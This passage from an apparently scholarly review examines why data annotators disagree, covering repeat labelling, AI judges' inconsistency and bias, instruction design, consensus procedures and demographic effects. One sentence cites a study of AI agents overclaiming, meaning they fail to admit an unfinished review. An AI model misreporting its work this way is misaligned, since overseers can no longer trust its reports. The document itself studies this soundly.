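Abercrombie and colleagues set out their comparison of the two kinds of agreement as a grid, which a team can apply to a whole dataset or to a single item:

| | Annotators often disagree with one another | Annotators mostly agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each mostly repeats her own labels** | Differing perspectives, subjective task | Straightforward task, good data |
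| **Each often changes her own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult task, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

The grid doesn't show whether an item in the bottom left is unclear or the annotators weren't paying attention.

The bottom right cell should be nearly empty. By the formula above, people with fixed tendencies can't disagree with themselves more than with one another, except by chance. For that to happen otherwise, something has to move everyone's answers in the same direction between the two rounds. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that movements such as #MeToo and Black Lives Matter might do this over longer periods.

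### Sixteen people, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues tried the grid on four tasks. For each, they used 50 items from a published dataset, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. In the two social tasks, annotators decide whether a text is offensive and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two tasks were linguistic. In language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether a word refers to anything (the "it" in "it's raining" does not). Thirty crowdworkers in the United States began the study, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

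The last column applies the formula to their results. It gives people's disagreement with themselves as a share of their disagreement with one another.

| Task | Agreement with one another | Agreement with own earlier label | Share of disagreement that looks random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
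| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Taken at face value, these rates imply that about three-quarters of the disagreement was random. Correcting for chance makes the labels look even less reliable, with an average kappa of 0.23 within annotators and 0.04 between them. The items were contested, so annotators would probably agree more, both with themselves and with each other, on a whole dataset.

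Abercrombie and colleagues found the largest share of lasting disagreement in language inference, which researchers often treat as objective. They had expected people to be more consistent on the social tasks, where people might have settled views, than on the linguistic ones, but the results did not support this.

A few careless workers can't account for the inconsistency. The least consistent person gave the same label again 67.5 percent of the time, and the most consistent 81.5 percent. Consistency varied much more between items than between people, with standard deviations of 16 and 4 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because each item was relabeled only 16 times while each person relabeled 200 items, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 11 points between items.

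On the grid, 40 percent of items came out as straightforward, 36.5 percent as ambiguous or difficult, and 14.5 percent as subjective. The remaining 9 percent were in the cell that should be nearly empty. With 16 repeats, an item's measured consistency can easily be 10 points too high or too low, so chance must have put some items in the wrong cell.

To check the grid, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relationship with the two kinds of agreement, and Abercrombie and colleagues concede that they failed to validate the grid. However, the two researchers hardly agreed with each other. Their kappas ranged from 0.02 on anaphora to 0.47 on language inference. Such unreliable marks would be unlikely to confirm even a correct grid, so the experiment is weak evidence against it.

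### Memory, time and changes of mind

Memory can make annotators look more consistent than they are. Suppose an annotator would contradict herself on 20 percent of items if she judged them all afresh. If she remembers her first answer to half the items and repeats it, she will contradict herself on only 10 percent.

Annotators are less likely to remember their first answers after a longer gap, but many teams don't leave one. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 language-processing papers that report repeat agreement. Fifteen don't give enough information to work out the gap, and most of the others repeated the items within a single session. Two papers compared gaps of different lengths. In word alignment (matching the words of a text to those of its translation), consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to a month. In sentiment ratings, it fell as the gap grew from minutes to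 days. These declines could come from fading memory or from a gradual change in annotators' views.

People also change their minds for good reasons. Someone interviewed by Harvey and colleagues pointed out that annotators' understanding of a concept changes as they work through the data. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of recognising social influence in texts, people labelled the same texts before and after the main part of the work. An annotator who learned a lot in between would have low repeat agreement because her labels had improved.

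Sometimes annotators change their labels and end up closer together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a set of texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with her own first scores. They may have come to understand the task in the same way. But the researchers had chosen some of the texts because the first scores were far apart, and the first scores of such texts tend to contain unusually large slips. A second round would usually bring new, smaller slips, so the new scores could match each other better than they matched the old ones even if the annotators' understanding of the task had not changed. Abercrombie and colleagues avoided this problem because they selected items using disagreements between people other than those who labelled the items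 twice.

An annotator's labels can also change in a pattern between rounds. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert annotated each myth three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. In two of the myths, the expert assigned much the same sequence of functions each time but often started a function one step earlier or later. In one of these myths, this happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance.

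A line-by-line comparison counts such a shift as separate contradictions, although the overall reading has barely changed. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it. The study had only one reader, who also wrote the labelling scheme, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

The choice of measure affects how stable people appear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, which the paper describes as high stability. But an average of 0.25 would result if one rating in four moved by one point and the rest stayed the same. Exact agreement would then be 75 percent, about the same as Abercrombie and colleagues found and considered low.

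### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Repeat agreement doesn't distinguish a defensible reading from a habitual mistake, so a team can also show annotators their earlier labels and ask whether they stand by them.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) returned to the same annotators for 500 language-inference items. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it and "neutral" otherwise. The four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, could give an item more than one label. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explained labels.

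At least a month later, the same four people saw every label-explanation pair for each item, including their own, without names. They judged independently whether each explanation made sense for its label and did not have to reach a consensus.

A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. If at least one did, the label counts as valid for that item. An item can have several valid labels.

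In one item, the premise is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose entailment because savouring something implies delight, and she later stood by this explanation. Two chose neutral, and one of them stood by it. The fourth chose contradiction because they took "savor" to mean "understand", but later rejected that explanation. Entailment and neutral are therefore both valid, and contradiction is an error.

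Before the second round, the 500 items had 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per item. The rule classed 129 of these, or 14.7 percent, as errors. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so many items still had more than one defensible answer. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed labels that their own annotators had not upheld.

The share of labels counted as errors depends on who judges the explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also calculated the share if at least two of the other three annotators had to accept an explanation for its label to survive. Under that rule, 27 percent of the labels would have been errors, including the entailment reading of "savor", which only one of the other three accepted. Letting annotators judge their own explanations keeps a lone dissenter's considered label, but it also keeps a mistake that an annotator makes twice.

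Vote counts are a poor substitute for asking annotators about their labels again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 most suspicious labels, only 42 were errors according to the annotators who had given them. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers per item found 35 errors, and the best method, which used annotators' judgements of each other's explanations, found 47. Deleting the top 100 labels on any of these lists would therefore have removed more valid labels than errors.

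In the second round, annotators saw their colleagues' explanations, so some may have rejected a label because a better argument persuaded them. Others may have recognised their own sentences and defended them. The 14.7 percent is not a general error rate, because the items came from a collection of cases where earlier annotators had disagreed.

VariErr seems to contradict Abercrombie and colleagues' results. Abercrombie and colleagues took their language-inference items from the same parent dataset, and their annotators changed 27 percent of their labels, whereas VariErr's annotators stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Training may explain some of the difference, but the annotators also answered different questions. An annotator who wavers between "neutral" and "entailment" may choose a different label each time and still think that both make sense. Her disagreement with a colleague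 could then be random even though neither label is an error.

### Does each annotator have her own truth?

Chew and colleagues applied their statistical model of annotators judging one another's work to the VariErr data and concluded that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared truth. In the model, a typical judge accepts a typical label about 90 percent of the time. The table shows how much acceptance varied with each source in the model. Its last column gives the acceptance rate one standard deviation below and above the average for each source.

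| Source | Variance | Acceptance rate, low and high |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1.16 | 76% and 97% |
| Items | 0.94 | 78% and 96% |
| Labeller-judge pairs | 0.23 | 86% and 94% |
| Labellers | 0.02 | 89% and 92% |

Their criterion for individual truths requires labellers and pairs to contribute far more variance than items. Here labellers and pairs together contribute only 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. The figures don't fit a single shared truth either, because that would require item variance to be far larger than everything else, but it is slightly smaller than judge variance.

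Chew and colleagues rely partly on the judge variance, which they take as a sign of lasting personal tendencies. It shows that some judges are stricter than others. But a judge with a high standard for explanations can reject a quarter of them without having an unusual view of which labels are correct.

Another of their models has a similar weakness. It counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected her own explanation. The model's estimates show large differences between annotators (a variance of 1.41) and almost none between items. But each annotator judges only her own labels here, so a high error rate could mean that she labelled carelessly or that she judged severely. The judgements of everyone's work suggest severity, because whose label was being judged made almost no difference.

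When Chew and colleagues instead scored labels against the item's consensus label, items accounted for more variance (0.55) than labellers did (0.09).

The evidence for camps is the pair variance, about a tenth of the total in the table, but this may instead come from people favouring their own explanations. In four of the 16 labeller-judge pairs, the labeller and the judge are the same person. If favouring their own explanations tripled the odds of acceptance in those four pairs, that alone would produce a pair variance of about 0.23.

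With only four annotators, the estimates are also very imprecise. If the four were a random sample, the true variance between annotators could plausibly be less than half the estimate or more than ten times the estimate.

Chew and colleagues also scored labels against the consensus, and report that ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error. But they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Only one label can be the consensus, so every ambiguous item has at least one "error" by definition.

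By the authors' own judgement, ambiguous items also had fewer errors, with odds about two-thirds of those for other items. Chew and colleagues infer that people found their decisions on such items coherent even when others disagreed. But an item can count as ambiguous because an author stood by a minority label, so the definition also produces some of this association. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations and does not show that ambiguity causes errors.

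They also note that they studied one task, and they expect most tasks to mix shared difficulty with individual interpretation. They add that they had no data on annotators' expertise or outlook, so what looks like one personal tendency may have several causes, and that they did not model learning or fatigue.

### AI judges that contradict themselves

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' output. Repeating a question tests an AI judge's consistency more cleanly than a person's, because a model in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier answer.

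In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each with the same instructions and settings, then calculated alpha across the runs as if each run were an annotator.

| Judge | Is a summary faithful to its source? | Which of two conversations is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

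Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 percent of conversation pairs. Much of this variation behaved like random error. On the summaries, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised every model's accuracy against human labels, for example from 69.8 to 72.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

The models' answers vary because the models choose words partly at random. Turning off this randomness lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, and Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that making the models more consistent worsens their performance. But the drops were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so the evidence for this trade-off is weak.

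Newer judges can be much more consistent, though some still change their verdicts with the randomness turned off. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated the same comparisons ten times on a cloud service. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. The changes were concentrated on close calls. They mostly averaged out for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, and the same models were at the top of the ranking every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving a review unfinished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91 percent of them. Most of the exceptions concerned the fine distinction between failing to mention a gap and claiming there was none.

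*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the wording of instructions, and disagreement between different judges. Repetition alone detects only the instability. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored at least 0.95 for repeatability but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69 percent of the time. A majority vote over repeated runs in the same order would not remove that bias.

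## Experiments that change the instructions or let annotators confer

Asking annotators the same question again shows whether they would repeat their answers, but not why they disagree. Changing the task and seeing whether the disagreement goes away can help explain it. If annotators stop disagreeing once the instructions are clearer, the old instructions were at least part of the cause. If they still disagree under rules that seem to cover the case, the cause is more likely the item, carelessness or the annotators' own views.

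### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of writing instructions. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own view, so the labels work like survey answers. Prescriptive instructions tell annotators to apply one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a company training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most teams never choose between the two, and end up with labels that neither record a range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

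They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
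| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group shows that the detail made the difference. Its members had to apply "the criteria" but had only a short definition, and they disagreed as much as people giving their own opinion, on much the same posts.

The detailed guidelines cut disagreement from 26 percent to 6 percent. The remaining 6 percent gives a rough upper limit on carelessness, because two annotators who applied the guidelines identically but each clicked the wrong button 3 percent of the time would disagree on about 6 percent of posts. If the descriptive group was no more careless than that, misclicks explain at most a quarter of its disagreement.

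Röttger and colleagues take the low agreement in the descriptive group as a sign that annotators held varied beliefs, but nobody labelled a post twice, so the study can't show whether those beliefs were stable. A rule can produce agreement among people with no firm view as well as among people whose firm views differ from it. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers changed about a quarter of their own labels for offensive language within two weeks, although those were contested items. Some of the disagreement in the descriptive group could also have come from annotators who would have changed their own labels.

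### The case for consensus

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, hold that disagreement indicates a badly designed or badly described task, unless the researchers want to collect different viewpoints. They start with judgements of similarity, which always depend on some standard. An annotator who counts members of the same category as similar will give "car" and "bicycle" a high rating, but one who counts only synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", will not. If the team doesn't say which standard to use, the two annotators are answering different questions. Likewise, Oortwijn and colleagues argue that when an answer depends on a set of beliefs about the world, researchers should tell annotators which set to judge from.

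Another of their examples is the statement "missiles explode", which annotators variously judged true of some, most or all missiles. "Some" makes sense for missiles that actually go off, and "all" for what missiles are capable of doing. Many teams drop disputed items like this one, but then the dataset gives no answer for exactly the cases where a system needs one. For data that will serve as ground truth, Oortwijn and colleagues therefore want agreement of 1, which they propose to reach in six steps, numbered from zero:

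- **Step 0.** The researchers settle their question and derive an annotation task from it.
- **Step 1.** They write the guidelines, ideally with the annotators. The labels should include "ambiguous", and anyone who uses it must say what is unclear.
- **Step 2.** The annotators agree on what the key concepts mean. The work stops here until they do.
- **Step 3.** Each annotator labels the items alone.
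- **Step 4.** The team compares the labels and lists the conflicts.
- **Step 5.** The team finds the cause of each conflict and deals with it accordingly.

If the cause of a disagreement in step 5 is an unclear guideline or a gap in someone's background knowledge, the team goes back to step 1 or 2. After a big change it relabels everything, including the items annotators agreed on, because they may have been using different definitions. An annotator who labelled two equivalent passages differently decides which label she meant, and anyone who made a simple mistake corrects it. Annotators who share the same concepts but read a passage differently give their reasons and try to persuade one another. If that fails, the team should flag the item and report the conflict. Oortwijn and colleagues advise against giving the last word to a "dictator", which can be a person or a voting rule, because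 a forced decision hides the flaw in the task.

They describe two teams that used the procedure. One scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence of his views on knowledge, and its kappa rose from 0.65 to 1. The other scored articles on the history of philosophy for how the authors chose their sources and how sweeping their claims were. Before discussion, its kappa was 0.71 overall but 0.45 on the questions about sweeping claims, a term the team had not defined. This team also resolved every conflict.

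Krippendorff warned that agreement reached by consensus doesn't show whether annotators outside the group could reproduce the labels. A better test of the procedure would be to give the finished guidelines to a second team whose members work separately.

The causes of disagreement in the second team don't fit the theory well. Unclear tasks or guidelines accounted for only 21 percent of the conflicts, and differences in expertise for another 10 percent. The team attributed 62 percent to inconsistent labelling and 7 percent to simple mistakes, so more than two-thirds came from annotators not following standards they accepted. Vague definitions may have caused some of the inconsistency. Annotators persuaded by their colleagues may also have described their earlier labels as inconsistent when they had really read the article differently.

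### What happens when annotators argue

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let crowdworkers discuss disputed labels without requiring them to agree. The 316 workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter, who discussed the case by text chat under pseudonyms. Each member then privately chose a label or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. After some workers dropped out, 206 groups had a two-to-one split and 102 were pairs who disagreed.

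In an analysis of 136 groups that started with a two-to-one split, about half unanimously adopted the majority's label. The others adopted the minority's label or stayed divided. The researchers don't report how often groups resolved their disagreements overall.

Workers' explanations of a dispute helped to predict whether their group would settle it. The odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group called the case subjective as when nobody did. They were less than a quarter as high when everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, and the same was true of contradictory evidence. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. Groups were no less likely to settle disputes in the task about sarcasm than in the task about where someone had lived.

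Discussion also made workers more accurate on 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only reconsidered their labels showed no detectable improvement, and neither did workers who first saw how others had voted, though these comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. The arguments therefore seem to have helped more than reconsidering did. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) report in *Cicero* that live argument raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a similar task, and from 66.7 to 98.8 percent on one based on the word game Codenames. All these tasks have right answers, but there is no answer key for whether a review is sarcastic, so a group that converges on a label may have found the truth or just a label everyone will accept.

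In Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups discussed disputed items and turned their disputes into general guidelines, for example that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New annotators then applied the guidelines, so nobody's label could reflect pressure from the discussion. Annotators rated the similarity of word pairs or the toxicity of comments by marking the range of ratings they would accept. A wide range means the annotator herself is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Ranges that overlap less than chance would predict indicate disagreement between annotators.

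With the guidelines, disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items (only five of the 50 in each task) fell by 22.2 percent for word pairs and 11.2 percent for comments. Over all items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. As in the Estonian subjectivity study, disagreement on the most disputed items could have fallen simply because they were chosen for their high initial disagreement. But giving annotators more context instead of guidelines did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same items, which is some evidence that the guidelines helped.

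Showing annotators the post that a comment replied to made them surer of their own ratings, but average disagreement between them rose by 3.5 percent. The rise was not significant by Chen and Zhang's standard. If the rise is real, clarifying what a comment meant may have exposed differences over what counts as toxic.

### Splitting one label into several questions

Annotators may not know when a category applies, or they may find that two categories apply at once. Clearer instructions can solve both problems, but a single label hides them. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by breaking each category into yes-or-no questions.

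The annotators sorted sentences from sales documents by the reason each gives for buying: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no reason at all. One sentence, about a product that automates data processing and frees staff for strategic work, could count as efficiency, as a better working life, or as safety, since automation reduces human error. Experts broke the three persuasive categories into nine questions and told annotators to count only what a sentence states explicitly.

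Five language models answered all nine questions for 4,699 sentences. The table covers five of the questions and includes only sentences for which at least one model answered yes.

| Does the sentence mention... | All five models said yes | Models split three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 44.9% | 23.3% |
| Financial gain | 31.3% | 22.9% |
| Brand reputation | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| User well-being | 15.9% | 35.8% |
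| A mandatory requirement | 20.1% | 38.2% |

If the models had tossed coins, they would have split three to two on 65 percent of such sentences and all said yes to 3 percent, so even the worst question produced far more agreement than guessing would. Rair and colleagues suggest that "mandatory" did badly because the question didn't specify whether it meant legally, contractually or operationally required. In their robustness check, the same five models had a lower rate of close splits on this question, 29.5 percent, but it was still among the worst.

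The second problem, at least as serious, was that the guidelines didn't say which category took priority when a sentence fitted several. Of the sentences that fitted any persuasive category, 44.6 percent fitted two or more, so annotators could answer every question identically and still choose different final labels. A tie-breaking rule or permission to give several labels would fix this, but better definitions would not. The 44.6 percent figure is on the high side, since one yes from one model was enough for a category to count.

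Five procurement experts then gave 389 of the sentences a single category each, and their kappa was about 0.28. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5 percent of the sentences that fitted any persuasive category, compared with about 15 percent for each of the other two pairs. The models' answers also overlapped most for that pair, which supports the diagnosis. When the experts saw 62 sentences a second time, they repeated between 71 and 90 percent of their labels, and the changes clustered where categories overlapped. Some of the disagreement therefore came from experts wavering between two labels that both fitted. Because the experts chose only categories, the study measures how consistently the nine questions are applied only for models.

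### Agreement without a change of mind

A disagreement can have two causes that are both necessary, which weakens the inference from these experiments. Suppose the four annotators in the earlier camps dataset were divided over sarcasm. If the team adds a rule that sarcasm counts as offensive, all four will say yes to the six split items, and alpha will rise from 0.56 to 1. Alpha will also rise to 1 if the rule says that sarcasm is not offensive. The share of comments labeled offensive will be 67 percent under the first rule and 33 percent under the second, even if no annotator has changed their mind. The annotators disagreed because the instructions left sarcasm open and because they felt differently about it. Oortwijn and colleagues are right that a fuller description of the task would have prevented the disagreement, but that doesn't show that the description was the only cause.

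Röttger and colleagues put their two questions to different people, so their results can't show how many annotators applied a rule they personally disagreed with. A team could find out by asking each annotator both questions.

Annotators may also agree without applying the rule. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes insecure workers who put the client's wishes ahead of their honest judgement to avoid losing pay. A worker who expects to lose money for unusual labels is safest guessing what other people will say.

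Even without such pressure, two people can miss the same rule. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about anxiety, two annotators agreed on 511 of 1,000 posts. The first author checked the posts against the guidelines and changed 120 of those agreed labels. In 57 cases, both annotators had put a post in the leftover category although a rule about news reports placed it elsewhere, at least in the first author's judgement.

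Discussion adds pressure from other annotators. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, watched three technologists settle disagreements over recordings of sleeping patients. In person, the discussion sometimes favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, so the researchers hid participants' identities in the online version, which 36 experts used. But some disputes came from the task itself, and ended without further argument as soon as the technologists adjusted how the screen displayed the signals.

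The 2018 crowdworker study included a poor test for majority pressure. The researchers compared the number of groups that adopted the majority's label with the number of all other groups, including those that never agreed. They found roughly equal numbers and concluded that their design discouraged groupthink. But if 68 of the 136 groups had adopted the majority's label, 20 had adopted the minority's and 48 had stayed divided, the test would have shown no pressure, even though groups had adopted the majority's label more than three times as often as the minority's. The researchers also gave workers a reason to converge by offering a bonus if everyone in a group chose the expert answer.

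The study's other results are mixed. The odds of reaching agreement were about half as high for groups split two to one as for evenly split pairs. This suggests that lone dissenters did not give in easily, although three people are also harder to bring to agreement than two. Groups in which one member did most of the writing agreed more often than groups whose members contributed equally, and on sentences with a known answer, their agreements were also more likely to be correct. The person who writes most may be the one who has understood the definition. The sarcasm sentences have no known answers, so nobody can check whether that person was right or only persistent.

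### When one standard is legitimate

Imposing one standard is legitimate when someone has the authority to set it and the labels are presented only as applications of it. The clearest case is a platform enforcing its own rules. Annotators then judge only whether a post breaks the rules, so an annotator who lets a forbidden post through because she finds it harmless has made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the standard visible, so people can object to it. They also warn that the standard may ignore minority views if the people who hold them have no part in choosing it.

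Agreement under such a rule measures how reproducibly annotators apply it. It doesn't show that the rule is good, that users accept it, or that a post is hateful in any wider sense. The labels become misleading if the platform publishes them as a general hate speech dataset, or if another developer uses them to train a system for people who never accepted the rule. The agreement will also be incomplete, because no guidelines cover every case and annotators' biases can persist despite explicit instructions.

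A platform that wants to learn how its users react to a post has to ask for their own views instead. Röttger and colleagues concede that low agreement may then come from annotators' errors as well as their beliefs. If the platform asked the same people both questions, it could also see which of its rules they would not have chosen.

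## Comparisons between groups of annotators

If conservatives and liberals label the same comments differently, or Brazilians and Egyptians do, the labels a platform gets when it asks people for their own views depend on whom it asks. Comparing groups can also reveal systematic disagreement without a second round of labelling. Misclicks should be about as common among conservatives as among liberals, so a gap between the two groups that is too wide to be due to chance probably has a lasting cause.

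### Political beliefs and offensive posts

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans, 59 percent of them liberal and 29 percent conservative. Each person rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The researchers then correlated people's politics with their average ratings for each kind of post.

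| Posts | Rating | Correlation with conservative politics | Share of variation in people's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racism | −0.44 | 19% |
| African American English | Racism | 0.08 (not quite significant) | 0.6% |
| Swearing | Offensiveness | 0.17 | 3% |

Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, but they rated the swearing as more offensive, so general leniency can't explain the pattern. A questionnaire on racist beliefs predicted the racism ratings of anti-Black posts better than politics did, with a correlation of −0.57. It measures resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. Some of the posts express much the same attitudes, so the correlation partly reflects that overlap. The annotators' own race mattered less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators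 rated them 3.59.

The shares in the table are for ratings averaged over five posts, which partly cancels out random errors. If annotators' racism ratings for any two anti-Black posts correlated at 0.3, politics would account for about 9 percent of the variation in ratings of a single post, compared with 19 percent for the five-post average.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Those who scored higher on the racist beliefs questionnaire again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with those ratings. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more racist and more offensive.

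Which political side applies a label more often depends on the material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to label content as hate speech. The correlation was about 0.14, which corresponds to about 2 percent of the variation.

### A sample matched to the US population

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited annotators who matched the US population in sex, age and race. For one task in their POPQUORN dataset, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. After allowing for differences between comments, Black annotators' ratings averaged 0.29 points higher than white annotators'. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group's. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. In a politeness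 task with 506 people, annotators with a college degree rated the same emails 0.15 points less polite than those who had only finished high school did.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because the analysis allowed for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one harsh annotator adds about 50 harsh ratings to their group's average. If annotators' general harshness accounts for a fifth of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between comments, the true margins of error are about 3.3 times as wide as the published ones. The gap between people aged 60 to 64 and the youngest group would then no longer be significant, but the gap between Black and white annotators would be.

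Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each annotator and found no clear overall effect of any demographic characteristic. They think the baselines may explain why their result differs from Pei and Jurgens's. But their method also pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they could have missed modest real differences.

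Some differences between groups depended on the comment. Older annotators' ratings rose more steeply with the number of hateful words than younger annotators' ratings did. In another dataset, on hate speech, age and ideology mattered only in combination. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and the reverse was true among liberals.

### Chatbot safety and comments rated in 21 countries

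Most datasets have too few labels per item to compare groups on a single item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, every conversation still had 104 ratings.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these conversations, in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait until the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters.

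Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings together with ratings that people in the United States and India gave to 990 other conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect across all conversations, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women, for example, were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe.

Demographics and the round of data collection together accounted for 28 percent of the variation, or 30 percent when the analysis allowed for combinations with race. These figures reflect more than demographics, because the rounds used different raters and partly different conversations, and the differences between rounds were the largest the researchers found. A model with only a baseline for each rater and each conversation, and no demographic information, explained 59 percent of the variation. Adding demographics and the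 collection round raised this to 60 percent.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected offensiveness ratings of 4,554 English comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each comment had at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. In most regions, people agreed slightly more with others from their region than with outsiders, but chance-corrected agreement was low in both cases (0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across them). The researchers also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, so people who shared values did not reliably agree more than people who shared a region.

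Davani and colleagues report that comments mentioning social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, divided the regions most. The standard deviation of the eight regions' majority votes was 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for randomly chosen contentious ones. However, if people in every region were evenly split on a comment, the majority votes would be random, and their standard deviation would average about 0.46 even though the regions did not differ. The figures could therefore mean that comments about social groups divide people within each region.

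### The ecological fallacy

Groups can differ clearly on average even when most of the variation lies within each group. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B call a comment offensive. If a team asks 100 people from each group, the two majority labels will be opposite about 95 percent of the time. But group membership accounts for very little of the variation between people:

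variance between groups ÷ total variance = 0.1² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04

The other 96 percent is variation within groups. Two people from the same group agree 52 percent of the time, and two people from different groups agree 48 percent of the time. Inferring what an individual thinks from a result about their group is called the ecological fallacy. For example, anyone who assumes that every member of group A finds the comment offensive will be wrong about 40 percent of them.

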